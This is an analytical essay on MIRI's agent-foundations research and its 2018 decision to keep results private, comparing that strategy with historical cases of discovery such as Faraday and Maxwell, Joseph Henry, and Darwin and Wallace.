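# Small closed research teams as a strategy for the foundational theory of AI alignment

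## MIRI, agent foundations and the meaning of deconfusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the risks from AI systems more capable than people. From 2013 to 2024 it had a small team working on the mathematical theory of agency, which studies what it takes for something to have goals, form beliefs and act on them. In 2018 its leaders decided to keep most new results private. They defended the decision partly by arguing from history that early conceptual progress often comes from a few people working apart from everyone else. Whether foundational research goes better that way is a general question about science, though it arose here from MIRI's aims.

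Those aims concern the alignment problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Building one requires making an agent that pursues the goals it has, specifying goals worth pursuing, and ensuring that the agent will help its programmers correct it, since early versions will contain mistakes. Most of the questions that Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could already work on were about how to design an agent that reliably reasons well and behaves as intended in situations its programmers never imagined.

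### From outreach to mathematics and back

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. He came to think this was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to the problem of making such systems safe. From about 2006 to 2012, under the name Singularity Institute, it mostly built communities of people interested in the problem and in better reasoning generally. MIRI (2025) describes its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, which oversimplifies this early period. MIRI (2013), written closer to the events, counted public outreach as a major part of its past work, particularly an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

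In 2013 the institute shifted its effort to mathematics. It had just taken its present name, passed its rationality courses to a separate organization, and sold or ceded the Summit to Singularity University. A research agenda followed in December 2014. In a July 2016 note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the staff announced a new title for the agenda, beginning with "Agent Foundations", to distinguish it from another that they would pursue in parallel. The team had only three researchers in the summer of 2015.

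In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work, heavier on engineering, in which researchers wrote software to test their intuitions about the same basic questions. It kept the technical details private and scaled the program back in 2020. Work on agent foundations continued alongside it. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, when its staff was largest.

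MIRI (2024) describes "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022, while its leaders looked for a new strategy. In 2023 they settled on policy and public communication, which became MIRI's main work in 2024. The agent-foundations team closed that year. By December 2025, MIRI had a communications team of about seven and a governance team drafting an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. It still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research.

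### What deconfusion means

MIRI's researchers called their goal *deconfusion*. Nate Soares, who led the institute at the time, defined it in a November 2018 MIRI strategy update as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares uses infinity as an example of confusion. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides of that equation gives 8 = 0. He could see that something was wrong but not where, and he thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. Manipulating the symbols more cleverly would not have helped, because neither he nor they had a definite meaning for "infinity".

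In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor defined two collections as having the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. If one adds eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, one can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on without end. The enlarged collection therefore has the same size as the original, so "8 plus infinity is infinity" is true and not especially strange. But removing all the counting numbers from the counting numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above 8 leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. The removed collections all have the same infinite size, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single value, and the step that led to 8 = 0, subtracting infinity from both sides, was never legitimate.

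By the age of twenty, Soares no longer had this trouble, because other people had taught him the concepts. He says he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700. Deconfusion is thus hard to achieve but comparatively easy to pass on. This matters for strategy because a few people might be able to do the work for everyone, provided they eventually share it.

Soares thinks something similar has already happened in discussions of AI risk. He recalls that in 1998, people who are now serious thinkers on the subject would say that a dangerous machine was no worry because "we could just unplug it", or that anything clever enough to kill us would be clever enough to see that it should not. Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could get past all that by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The comparison with Cantor is a little flattering,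 because anyone can check Cantor's pairing, while it is open to dispute whether the objections of 1998 were confusions or just positions that MIRI rejects. This is a difficulty for deconfusion as a research goal, since a team needs some way to tell whether it has become less confused or merely more confident. Soares conceded that, for the moment, outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

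### Naming the problem before solving it

An early version of the argument for doing deconfusion before building anything appears in MIRI's 2013 strategy. MIRI divided its open questions into "philosophy problems", which were too confusing for anyone to state crisply, and "math problems", which a mathematician with the right training could take up at once. Examples were, respectively, how to extrapolate human values and a logical obstacle to a system trusting its own modified successors. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy problems into math problems over time, as Claude Shannon had done for information in 1948.

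Soares argued the case at more length in an essay for MIRI (2015), using the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued that there had to be a man inside. He was right about the man, but he also argued that no machine could play chess at all, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, and no move in chess does. In 1950 Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly by listing every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game, then working backward from the finished positions to the best first move. No computer could complete this calculation, but practical chess programs use shortcuts to search parts of the same tree of moves. A programmer with only Poe's concepts would not have been ready to write such a program.

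Soares took a test from this, which was whether anyone could write the program if computing power were unlimited. Someone could for chess, but he thought nobody knew how to for a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible, even though that goal is easy to state (diamond is carbon atoms, each bonded to four others). The machine would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep finding them after it had learned better physics and its model contained protons, neutrons and electrons instead. Soares concluded that a concept was missing, and that faster hardware would not supply it.

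Soares and Fallenstein grant that application has often come before theory, but they argue that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come first, because success in tests does not justify enough confidence. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, to produce an oscillating circuit. One of its designs used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test but would not have worked away from other computers. Soares and Fallenstein argue that knowing why a system will behave well outside the laboratory requires an exact account of the problem it is meant to solve, and that researchers could work on that account before any such system existed.

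Yudkowsky made much the same point in a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which MIRI published in October 2018. Its characters want to reach the Moon but don't have Newton's mechanics. One of them, a researcher, studies how to fire an ideal cannonball around a perfectly spherical Earth with no air. When a visitor objects that no spacecraft will ever be launched from a cannon, she agrees, but answers that anybody able to steer a rocket to the Moon could easily solve the cannonball problem, so it is alarming that nobody can. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, argues that theory would help but would not suffice, since a Moon landing also required solving a host of other problems, many of them at least as hard. That seems right, and it limits what the analogy can show. Chess and rocketry give some reason to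 think that a precise statement of a problem can be indispensable. They give much less reason to think that it is "half the battle", as Soares put it in 2018, and none to think that a few people working privately are the ones to find it.

### A reasoner inside its own world

*Agent foundations* is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how it reasons, makes decisions and models a world that contains it. Most of the difficulty comes from the agent being part of the world, since it must then model something larger than itself.

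*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and as he plays he rules out the games that do not fit what he sees. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change.

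In the standard theory of rational belief, a reasoner starts with a list of complete descriptions of how the world might be and rules some out with each observation. This suits Alexei, but Emmy's head is a small part of the world and has no room for even one detailed description of the whole. Even if she stored something short, such as the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, she could work out very little of what follows from them, and she cannot test a hypothesis without knowing what it predicts. She has to use rough models, of tables and chairs rather than particles, and move between models that do not quite agree. Demski and Garrabrant found no good account in standard probability theory of how she should do this.

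A bigger head would not solve all of Emmy's problems, either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road that is still under construction. The builders will see her map and deliberately build something different, so any map she draws will be wrong. Emmy has a similar problem because her beliefs are part of the world they describe. They affect what she does, and what other people do if they can predict her.

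The same problem affects AIXI, the best-known formal model of an ideal agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses its actions by weighing every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself. If two such agents share a world, each faces an environment that is not among those it considers, so the usual guarantees of good performance no longer hold. Researchers outside MIRI have continued to work on this problem since *Embedded Agency*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI's failure in these terms as part of a theory of several agents learning together.

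Besides the modeling question, Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can compare its options when its own choice is itself part of the world it is reasoning about, how it can make a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals, and how it can keep its own parts from working against each other. The successor question bears most clearly on alignment, because a person who builds a system more intelligent than herself and wants it to keep helping her faces the same problem.

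### Small, closed and insular

When Soares defended the 2018 policy, he pointed to early scientists who were "solitary or geographically isolated". That phrase can cover very different conditions, from a scientist who works alone but publishes everything she finds to one on a remote island who gets every journal by post.

Here, a team is *small* if it has between a few and about twenty researchers working on one problem. It is *closed* if it does not release its results, though it may read everything that others publish. It is *insular* if it takes in little criticism and few methods or people from outside its own circle. A team of any size can be closed, insular, both or neither.

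MIRI's early work shows that a team can be small without being closed or insular. MIRI (2013) lists four participants in its first research workshop, held in November 2012. Only Yudkowsky worked for the institute; one participant came from the University of California, Berkeley, and two from Google. Different employers do not guarantee different views, but the response to a draft of a mathematical result that the institute posted on its blog around that time is better evidence. Within hours, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it.

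A weapons laboratory with thousands of staff is closed but not small, and it need not be insular if it recruits widely and brings in outside reviewers with clearance. A large school of thought can publish every paper it writes and still be insular, if it hires only its own students and answers only its own members' objections. After 2018, MIRI was closed by policy but did not set out to be insular. Soares and his colleagues hoped that contact with the fast-moving field of deep learning would spark ideas. In practice, closure does push a team toward insularity, because outsiders cannot criticize work they have not seen, but a team can resist this, for instance by showing its results in confidence to people likely to disagree.

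Evidence about one of these properties may not apply to the others. Comparisons of small and large research groups are evidence about smallness, but those that rely on published papers leave out closed teams. Counts of how often separate people make the same discovery are evidence about closure, not about team size, because they indicate how soon somebody else would find what a team withholds. Cases where war or politics cut a scientific community off from foreign work are mainly evidence about insularity, though such communities often could not send their own results abroad either. MIRI's record from 2018 on combines smallness with closure and perhaps some insularity, so it cannot by itself show which of them affected the results.

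## The 2018 case for a small team that keeps its results private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares signed the announcement, which several staff members had helped write. Under the policy, most results would stay "internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, and Soares expected that decision would usually depend on a specific safety benefit.

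MIRI was already cautious about releasing results before 2018. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalled how anxiously the staff had checked that logical induction was not dangerous before they released it. Logical induction is MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The 2018 policy changed the default, so that results MIRI would normally have released eventually would now stay private unless it decided otherwise.

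Soares said that he was trying to convey what he believed, and was not offering an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same. Setting his reasons out as premises therefore makes them look tighter than he claimed they were, but it helps in judging them separately. At its strongest, the case is roughly this:

1. Smarter-than-human AI will arrive at an unknown date, and will probably be catastrophic if nobody understands alignment by then, so the speed of research matters a great deal.
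2. Deconfusions come in series, because researchers cannot reach some of them until others have matured.
3. Deconfusions regularly come from relatively small communities, and they spread quickly once the concepts are coherent.
4. Until then, half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders.
5. Explaining ideas to outsiders takes time and attention away from having them.
6. Some insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and it is very hard to tell in advance which ones.
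7. Researchers who know this and expect to publish will shy away from much of the territory where the answers may lie.
8. People working alone or far from their colleagues have often done early-stage science, perhaps because they could describe things in new terms without constantly translating back into the old ones.

If all this is true, a small team should concentrate on research and keep its results private while they are immature. Soares said that MIRI's findings would have to reach the people building AI to be of any use, and he did not propose keeping the results private forever.

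### Why a few people might be enough

Suppose alignment takes ten insights, each of which depends on the one before and takes a team a year. Hiring a second team to work on the tenth would achieve nothing, since nobody could yet state the problem. But if the first team spends a fifth of each year writing papers, skipping them would let it finish in eight years instead of ten.

This example assumes that only one team is working on each step. If five teams are looking for the first insight and the one that finds it tells the others, they can all start on the second sooner. If that team keeps the insight to itself, it delays the other four. Because the steps must be done in order, there is good reason not to spread people over the later ones, but there is also reason to publish each step promptly, unless nobody else is on the same path. Soares thought hardly anyone else was on the same path.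 He named Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, as one other researcher taking a "straight shot" at the core problems, but he believed that most of the research prompted by concern about advanced AI was really aimed at outreach.

Soares concluded from the claim about small communities, and from the serial nature of the work, that MIRI should not spend its efforts on influencing the wider field. The claim was not a defense of secrecy, though it is easily mistaken for one. His examples were a very small sample chosen from successes: Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell in the physics of electromagnetism, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for how fast clear concepts can spread.

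Soares also wrote of small communities "thinking the right kinds of thoughts". Anyone can explain a small group's failure by saying its thoughts were the wrong kind, so the premise helps in choosing a strategy only if one can recognize the right kind beforehand. As signs of the right kind, Soares offered MIRI's record, which included logical induction and new theories of rational decision, along with its researchers' shared taste for foundational questions and his sense that their intuitions were becoming easier to pass on. He called the record a success "according to me, at least".

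### Half-formed ideas and the price of explaining them

Soares compared MIRI's current research to Faraday's journals, which contain hundreds of pages of experiments and diagrams guided by an intuition that Faraday could not put into equations. Maxwell later expressed it all in a few lines, and most practical scientists were better off waiting for his version. Soares thought that AI researchers would likewise lose little by not seeing MIRI's rough work, since they had no practical use even for its finished theories. By Soares's account, however, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday, so a closed team would need to already include someone who could formalize its rough work.

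Soares inferred that outsiders had not been getting much out of MIRI's papers, and he had some direct evidence for this. He kept meeting people who had read the papers, tried to work out what the research was for, and got it badly wrong. But the papers may just have been hard to follow. Soares admitted that he and other senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing, and he apologized that his academic papers did a poor job of saying what he had been confused about. If so, explaining the research better would have been a more natural remedy than publishing less of it.

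Explaining results to outsiders certainly took time. While working on the new program, Soares stumbled on a solution to the original version of a problem on MIRI's agenda, how a system can trust its own modified successors. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because he was no longer putting much time into writing. Yet he also said that researchers became less confused in the course of writing the logical induction paper. A team that stops writing for outsiders may lose this benefit. It can keep the benefit by writing equally careful papers for itself, but then it saves less time.

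### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

AI researchers use the word *capabilities* for what a system can do, as opposed to whether it does what people want. MIRI worried that an insight into alignment might also be an insight into capabilities. Soares explained the worry with two analogies from mathematics.

A computer stores most numbers to a limited number of digits, so rounding errors can build up unnoticed. Interval arithmetic deals with this by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. To three decimal places, for example, the square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. Squaring both bounds and rounding outward gives an interval from 1.999 to 2.003, which contains the right answer, 2, and shows how far off a single figure might have been. Discovering this method takes careful thought about errors, but it doesn't help anyone speed up the matrix multiplications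 that modern AI depends on. If insights into alignment are like this, Soares said, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible once they are easy to communicate, so that people building AI will adopt them.

Insights into alignment might instead resemble probability theory. Probability theory alone does not enable anyone to build a network that recognizes pictures of cats, and a programmer can build one without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. Alignment insights of this kind might open up new ways of making AI more powerful, so it is much less clear that releasing them would do good.

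Soares did not claim to know which analogy was right. He thought it very difficult to foresee what ideas might follow from an insight five or ten years later, and he took this as a reason for delay, "potentially very long delays". Such delays are hard to reconcile with his urgency. He acknowledged that if the methods of 2018 were already close to producing smarter-than-human AI, there would be little time for MIRI's theories to influence capabilities. A nearer deadline therefore makes publishing less risky and withholding useful results more harmful. He answered that people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left, and that he did not want to commit to a course that was safe only if there was little. This is a fair reason for caution, but one still cannot give full weight to both the deadline and the worry about capabilities.

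### Closed rooms

The premise about self-censorship is the most unusual of the eight. Soares reported that many MIRI researchers, himself included, shied away from an insight if they had not yet thought through how it might advance AI capabilities. Usually they had not, because doing so takes a lot of effort. He believed that they were avoiding a wide range of ideas, which might well include most of the deep ones they were looking for.

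MIRI tried closed retreats and closed research rooms, where everybody knew that nothing said would be shared outside the group, except perhaps after a long and irritating procedure and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely. The 2018 policy extended this arrangement to most of the institute's work. Researchers could tell colleagues about an idea immediately, and MIRI would consider the idea's dangers only if somebody wanted to release it more widely.

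All of this evidence is self-reported. Soares did not say how many people took part or whether the freer sessions led to better results, and he did not compare the closed retreats with open ones. Several days together with few interruptions might also help people think more freely, even without secrecy. To separate the two effects, MIRI could have held similar retreats with and without the promise of secrecy and asked someone who did not know which was which to judge the ideas.

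The reports are still believable, since most people have been more adventurous in private than in front of an audience. But a team can talk privately this month and publish the best ideas next year, so the reports support temporary privacy more strongly than keeping most results private indefinitely. MIRI's own culture may also have caused some of the inhibition. The institute encouraged a security mindset in which many ideas near alignment were "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", and researchers who did not think this way would have less to gain from privacy.

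### What each premise supports

The premises do not all support the same kind of team, and different observations would tell against them.

| Claim | What it supports | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time is short | None of the three properties directly; it makes speed important | AI progress stalling for decades |
| Deconfusions come in series | Smallness, weakly | Separate groups solving parts in any order and fitting them together later |
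| Small communities produce them | Smallness | A fair sample of attempts, failures included, in which small groups did no better than large ones |
| Half-formed ideas do not help outsiders | Closure, until the ideas mature | Outsiders turning a team's rough notes into results |
| Explaining costs research time | Closure | Open teams advancing just as fast, or researchers finding their mistakes by writing |
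| Insights may speed up capabilities | Closure | Published alignment theory adding nothing to capabilities over many years |
| Expecting to publish inhibits thought | Closure, at least for a time | Open retreats producing equally good ideas |
| Early work goes well in isolation | Isolation | Early-stage scientists turning out to have relied on constant exchange with others |

Soares argued mostly for keeping results private, and his reasons would apply equally to a laboratory of two hundred people. He was not trying to keep MIRI small. He was pleased that the new program could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas the older work had needed a rare kind of mathematician, and he ended the announcement with a long appeal for recruits. He thought a small group could be enough, which is a weaker claim than that a small group is best.

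Isolation has the least support in the 2018 case. The remark about solitary scientists comes in a passage on attention, where Soares also mentioned startup founders who had found it useful to work in "stealth mode". He said that MIRI did not see this speed-up as a major consideration on its own. He also hoped that contact with deep learning would spark ideas. The case was thus mainly for keeping results private, and it supported isolation only in the limited sense of not having to worry about an audience.

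### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less feedback and fewer ideas from visitors, remote scholars and other institutions.
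- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting.
- Keeping research private would bring social costs and administrative work.

Of the policy's drawbacks, Soares planned to work hard to offset only the effect on hiring. That summer MIRI had taken six interns and thirty summer fellows, and it was also running four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, which had taken over MIRI's rationality courses. Soares was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, because he thought they made little use of MIRI's ideas. He wrote that MIRI would probably face the remaining drawbacks in full.

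Reduced outside feedback was probably the most serious of the remaining drawbacks, since a team trying to judge its own deconfusion needs critics who do not share its assumptions. MIRI knew it would have fewer such critics. Soares called the loss of collaboration with outsiders pursuing deconfusion "a real cost and not worth dismissing", and invited them to get in touch or consider joining.

The early figures on hiring and fundraising do not show how much closed research hurt either one. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counted three additional research staff since the fundraiser of late 2017 and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019, but most of the period it counted came before the announcement. Four days after the announcement, MIRI opened its next fundraiser, which raised $946,981 from 345 donors. This was well above the first target of $500,000 but below the second of $1.2 million,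 and nobody knows what those donors, or others, would have given if the research had been open. The difficulty for donors lasted. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked how many hours had gone into the withheld projects and whether any were still active. A MIRI employee confirmed that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up progress toward superintelligence, but thought the reader was overestimating how much work it had withheld for that reason.

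Soares admitted another drawback. The longer MIRI withheld a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely it became that somebody would waste effort finding it independently. Independent discovery also weakens the safety case for secrecy, because a team cannot keep a dangerous idea out of circulation for long if others are about to find it. If nobody else would find the idea for decades, secrecy gives more protection, but people who could have made good use of it go without it for just as long. Soares's best answer seems to be that secrecy kept MIRI's choice open, which matters because no one can take back a published result. MIRI could later decide to tell everybody, or only other closed safety groups, and it would know more by then.

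He explained that the same drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money, and it no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

### Reactions in 2018 and 2019

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described the policy as a break with the openness of computer science, where researchers routinely post papers online before review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the outlet that the step was useful, if only because it would generate data on what happens when an AI research organization does this. OpenAI had said in its charter that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. Clark's point is good, though secrecy also limits the data. Outsiders can see whether a closed institute keeps its staff and donors, but they mostly have to rely on the institute's own account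 of how good its research is.

A longer discussion followed on the forum LessWrong, under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the announcement. Ben Pace defended the policy with a passage by the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948. In those years Grothendieck learned to ignore his teachers, who thought a term like "volume" too obvious to define, and ask what it meant. Decades later, he judged that many of his more gifted contemporaries had left less of a mark on mathematics because they never stepped outside the framework they were given. Pace found MIRI's argument about focus "trivially correct" in this light. The passage describes deconfusion very well, but Grothendieck was praising independent judgment, not recommending that researchers withhold results, and he went on to describe a mathematical world that had welcomed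 him. One great mathematician's memories also cannot show how often people who work alone fail to produce anything useful.

David Manheim recognized the problem of self-censorship from biosecurity, where people avoid publicly discussing how to prevent certain threats in case they give somebody ideas. He agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside. His agreement gives the premise some support from outside MIRI, although he noted that the issues are different. People in biosecurity often know which misuse they fear, whereas MIRI's researchers worried about consequences they could not foresee.

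Pace also thought closure was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of alignment research. He accepted it because MIRI had said it was aiming only at research progress for the next few years. Donald Hobson objected that research progress and field-building are harder to separate than this implied. He argued that many of the people who would eventually make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that somebody who might join MIRI in five years would prepare by reading its work now. He suggested that MIRI post even rough scraps once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would get through them. MIRI could answer that its workshops and fellowships already prepared future researchers, and that becoming confident the scraps were safe was the slow part. But a workshop reaches a few dozen people MIRI has already found, and Hobson was concerned with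 potential researchers it didn't yet know about.

A commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited aims, said it would be frustrating to rediscover what MIRI already knew, but could see why MIRI was keeping its results private. Soares's invitation to get in touch partly addresses this problem, but only for people who suspect that MIRI has something relevant to their project.

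John Maxwell pointed out that NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software separately and lets the three programs vote, on the theory that they are unlikely all to have a bug in the same place. He thought that several independent safety teams might likewise catch each other's fatal flaws. This is a better argument for separate teams than anything in the announcement, because teams that constantly borrow from each other tend to share their mistakes. But the method depends on somebody comparing the results, which is impossible if a team never shows its work. Maxwell added that researchers would have to put aside their egos and their preference for their own inventions, which he called "a big if".

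The policy allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI, wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that his research would stay public by default because he thought it was important to share it with other safety and machine-learning researchers. MIRI had agreed that this was reasonable. One reply to his post read the policy generously, as meaning that a research program should be public, without any bureaucracy, if everyone in it thinks it obviously should be. The reply also warned that the field's incentives favor publication so strongly that people will often call a result obviously safe when the evidence does not warrant it. Easy exceptions seem at odds with the closed retreats, where researchers felt free partly because releasing an idea was slow and irritating.

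Another reply advised, "Do not accept secrets lightly", because of what secrecy does to the person who keeps the secrets. Someone who knows things she must not reveal can no longer give the true reasons for her beliefs, and has to watch what she says to outsiders. The commenter wrote that after a while, taking part in public discussion is not worth the effort for almost anyone in that position. MIRI had said it would fully accept the social drawbacks of secrecy, but it had listed them next to logistics. If the commenter is right, these drawbacks also affect whether a closed team stays in contact with people who might correct it.

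## Case histories of breakthroughs made alone, in parallel or in secret

Soares's main historical example of a breakthrough by a small community was Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell's work on electricity and magnetism. In MIRI's 2018 account, Maxwell turned the intuitions in Faraday's laboratory notes into equations. But Faraday published his findings throughout his career, and Maxwell was one of several people who put them into mathematical form.

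### Faraday, Maxwell and Henry

In 1821 Faraday, working at the Royal Institution in London, found that a wire carrying a current will circle a magnet, and that a magnet will circle the wire. He published the result the same year. Gross (2009), in *The Continuity of Scientific Discovery and Its Communication*, describes how Faraday then built pocket-sized versions of the apparatus and posted them to scientists abroad so that they could see the motion. André-Marie Ampère demonstrated the experiment at the Academy of Sciences in Paris that December, although he did not accept Faraday's interpretation.

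In 1831 Faraday discovered induction, in which a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. He wound two coils of wire on opposite sides of an iron ring, and connected one to a battery and the other to a galvanometer, whose needle moves when a current flows. The needle jumped when he connected the battery, came to rest while the battery's current was steady, and jumped the other way when he disconnected it. The Royal Society heard his paper that November, but its new refereeing procedure delayed the printing. According to Al-Khalili (2015), in *The birth of the electric machines*, Faraday wrote to the society's secretary in January 1832, worried that French scientists would hear of his results in conversation and publish them first. The paper was the first of thirty in his series *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, which ran until 1856.

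Maxwell worked from these papers. In the preface to his 1873 treatise, partly reprinted in *Maxwell on Faraday* (2009), he recalled resolving to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read through the *Researches*. He also attended Faraday's lectures as a young man. Faraday's laboratory diary is a separate document, first printed in the 1930s. MIRI's comparison of its own rough work to Faraday's journal therefore omits the fact that Faraday himself turned the journal into papers. According to Gross, Faraday reordered his experiments in the 1821 paper to show readers the result as clearly as possible. Soares thought that most practical scientists could skip Faraday and wait for Maxwell, but Maxwell advised students to read the *Researches* because he believed people absorb a science most completely "in the nascent state".

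Putting Faraday's ideas into equations took several people and more than thirty years. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, notes that Franz Neumann gave a mathematical form of the law of induction in 1845. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, also made substantial progress, and Maxwell said he owed Thomson most of what he knew of the subject. Maxwell published papers in 1856, 1861–62 and 1865, the last of which had twenty equations in twenty variables. Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz usually get the credit for the compact modern form, though Longair thinks it required only simple changes. Others also helped with Faraday's mistakes. His first paper on induction gave the wrong direction for the induced current, and he drew the correct relation in his notebook too late to change the paper. Emil Lenz stated a general rule for the direction in 1834.

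Joseph Henry, a teacher in Albany, New York, discovered electromagnetic induction independently of Faraday. He taught for seven hours a day, and the American Institute of Physics profile *Joseph Henry* quotes his complaint that half of this was the "drudgery" of teaching arithmetic to sixty boys. In *On the Production of Currents and Sparks of Electricity from Magnetism* (1832), Henry reported coiling about thirty feet of copper wire around an iron bar that lay across the poles of a powerful electromagnet, and connecting the coil to a galvanometer. When an assistant lowered the magnet's battery into acid to start the current, the needle swung 30 degrees west and then returned to rest. When the assistant lifted the battery out, the needle swung about 20 degrees east. Henry wrote that he had succeeded before he knew Faraday's method.

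Henry's own account casts doubt on Al-Khalili's claim that Henry discovered induction a few months before Faraday and lost the credit because he published later. Henry began building a large magnet in August 1831, had to stop, and resumed only a few weeks before he wrote his paper. Either way, induction would probably have become known within a year or so without Faraday. The two men also influenced each other. Longair says Faraday learned of Henry's electromagnets in 1831 and immediately had the idea for his own experiment. Henry fits Soares's phrase "geographically isolated" much better than Faraday does, but he seems to have gained little from his isolation. He had less time for research, and news of results in London reached him late and in fragments.

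Part of MIRI's example still holds. Science 2.0's *Maxwell and Faraday* quotes a passage in which Maxwell suggested that science may have gained because Faraday was not a professional mathematician. Maxwell wrote that Faraday did not feel obliged to present his results in a form mathematicians would like, so he was "left at leisure to do his proper work". This is close to Soares's explanation of why isolation might help early-stage science. But Faraday had this freedom while publishing everything important. In 2018 MIRI also encouraged its researchers to worry less about appealing to a wide audience in the work they did publish, and this practice resembles Faraday's approach more than secrecy does.

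Soares found the case of Archimedes even more striking, because Archimedes did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before it became a teachable subject. He lived in Syracuse, far from the scholars of Alexandria, but he sent them his results. In a letter to one of them, Eratosthenes, he explained how he found areas and volumes by imagining thin slices balanced on a lever, and said he hoped others would use the method to discover theorems he had missed. The letter was lost until 1906, when Johan Heiberg recognized it under the text of a medieval prayer book. By then mathematicians had invented calculus without it. Archimedes was isolated, but he was trying to publish, and the people who could have used his method went without it by accident.

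### Darwin and Wallace

Charles Darwin is a better example of a scientist who withheld a major idea. He arrived at natural selection in 1838 after reading Thomas Malthus on population. In 1844 he wrote an essay of about 230 pages and left his wife instructions to publish it if he died. Over the next fourteen years he confided his theory to a few people, including the botanist Joseph Hooker and the geologist Charles Lyell. He remained active in the scientific community during this time, publishing on volcanic islands and barnacles and writing to a great many naturalists and animal breeders for facts.

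Alfred Russel Wallace was collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, weeks from London by post. He had also read Malthus, and while ill with fever in February 1858 he thought of natural selection too. He sent an essay on it to Darwin, who received it that June. On 1 July, Hooker and Lyell presented Wallace's essay to the Linnean Society along with extracts from Darwin's unpublished writings. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* followed in November 1859.

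Darwin used the years of delay to gather evidence and work through objections, which made the *Origin* more persuasive than a short statement of the idea. The 1858 papers attracted little attention, and hardly anyone noticed when Patrick Matthew published the principle in 1831, in an appendix to a book about timber for ships. These facts support Soares's view that an idea spreads better once its author has made it coherent. However, Darwin's 1844 essay was already coherent, and historians disagree about whether he held it back out of fear or was just busy with other work.

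### Non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid's parallel postulate amounts to the claim that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line. For two thousand years mathematicians tried to prove it from Euclid's other assumptions. Most assumed that only one geometry was possible, so they treated strange consequences of denying the postulate as signs of an approaching contradiction. But one can assume without contradiction that many lines through the point never meet the given line, and the result is a different geometry.

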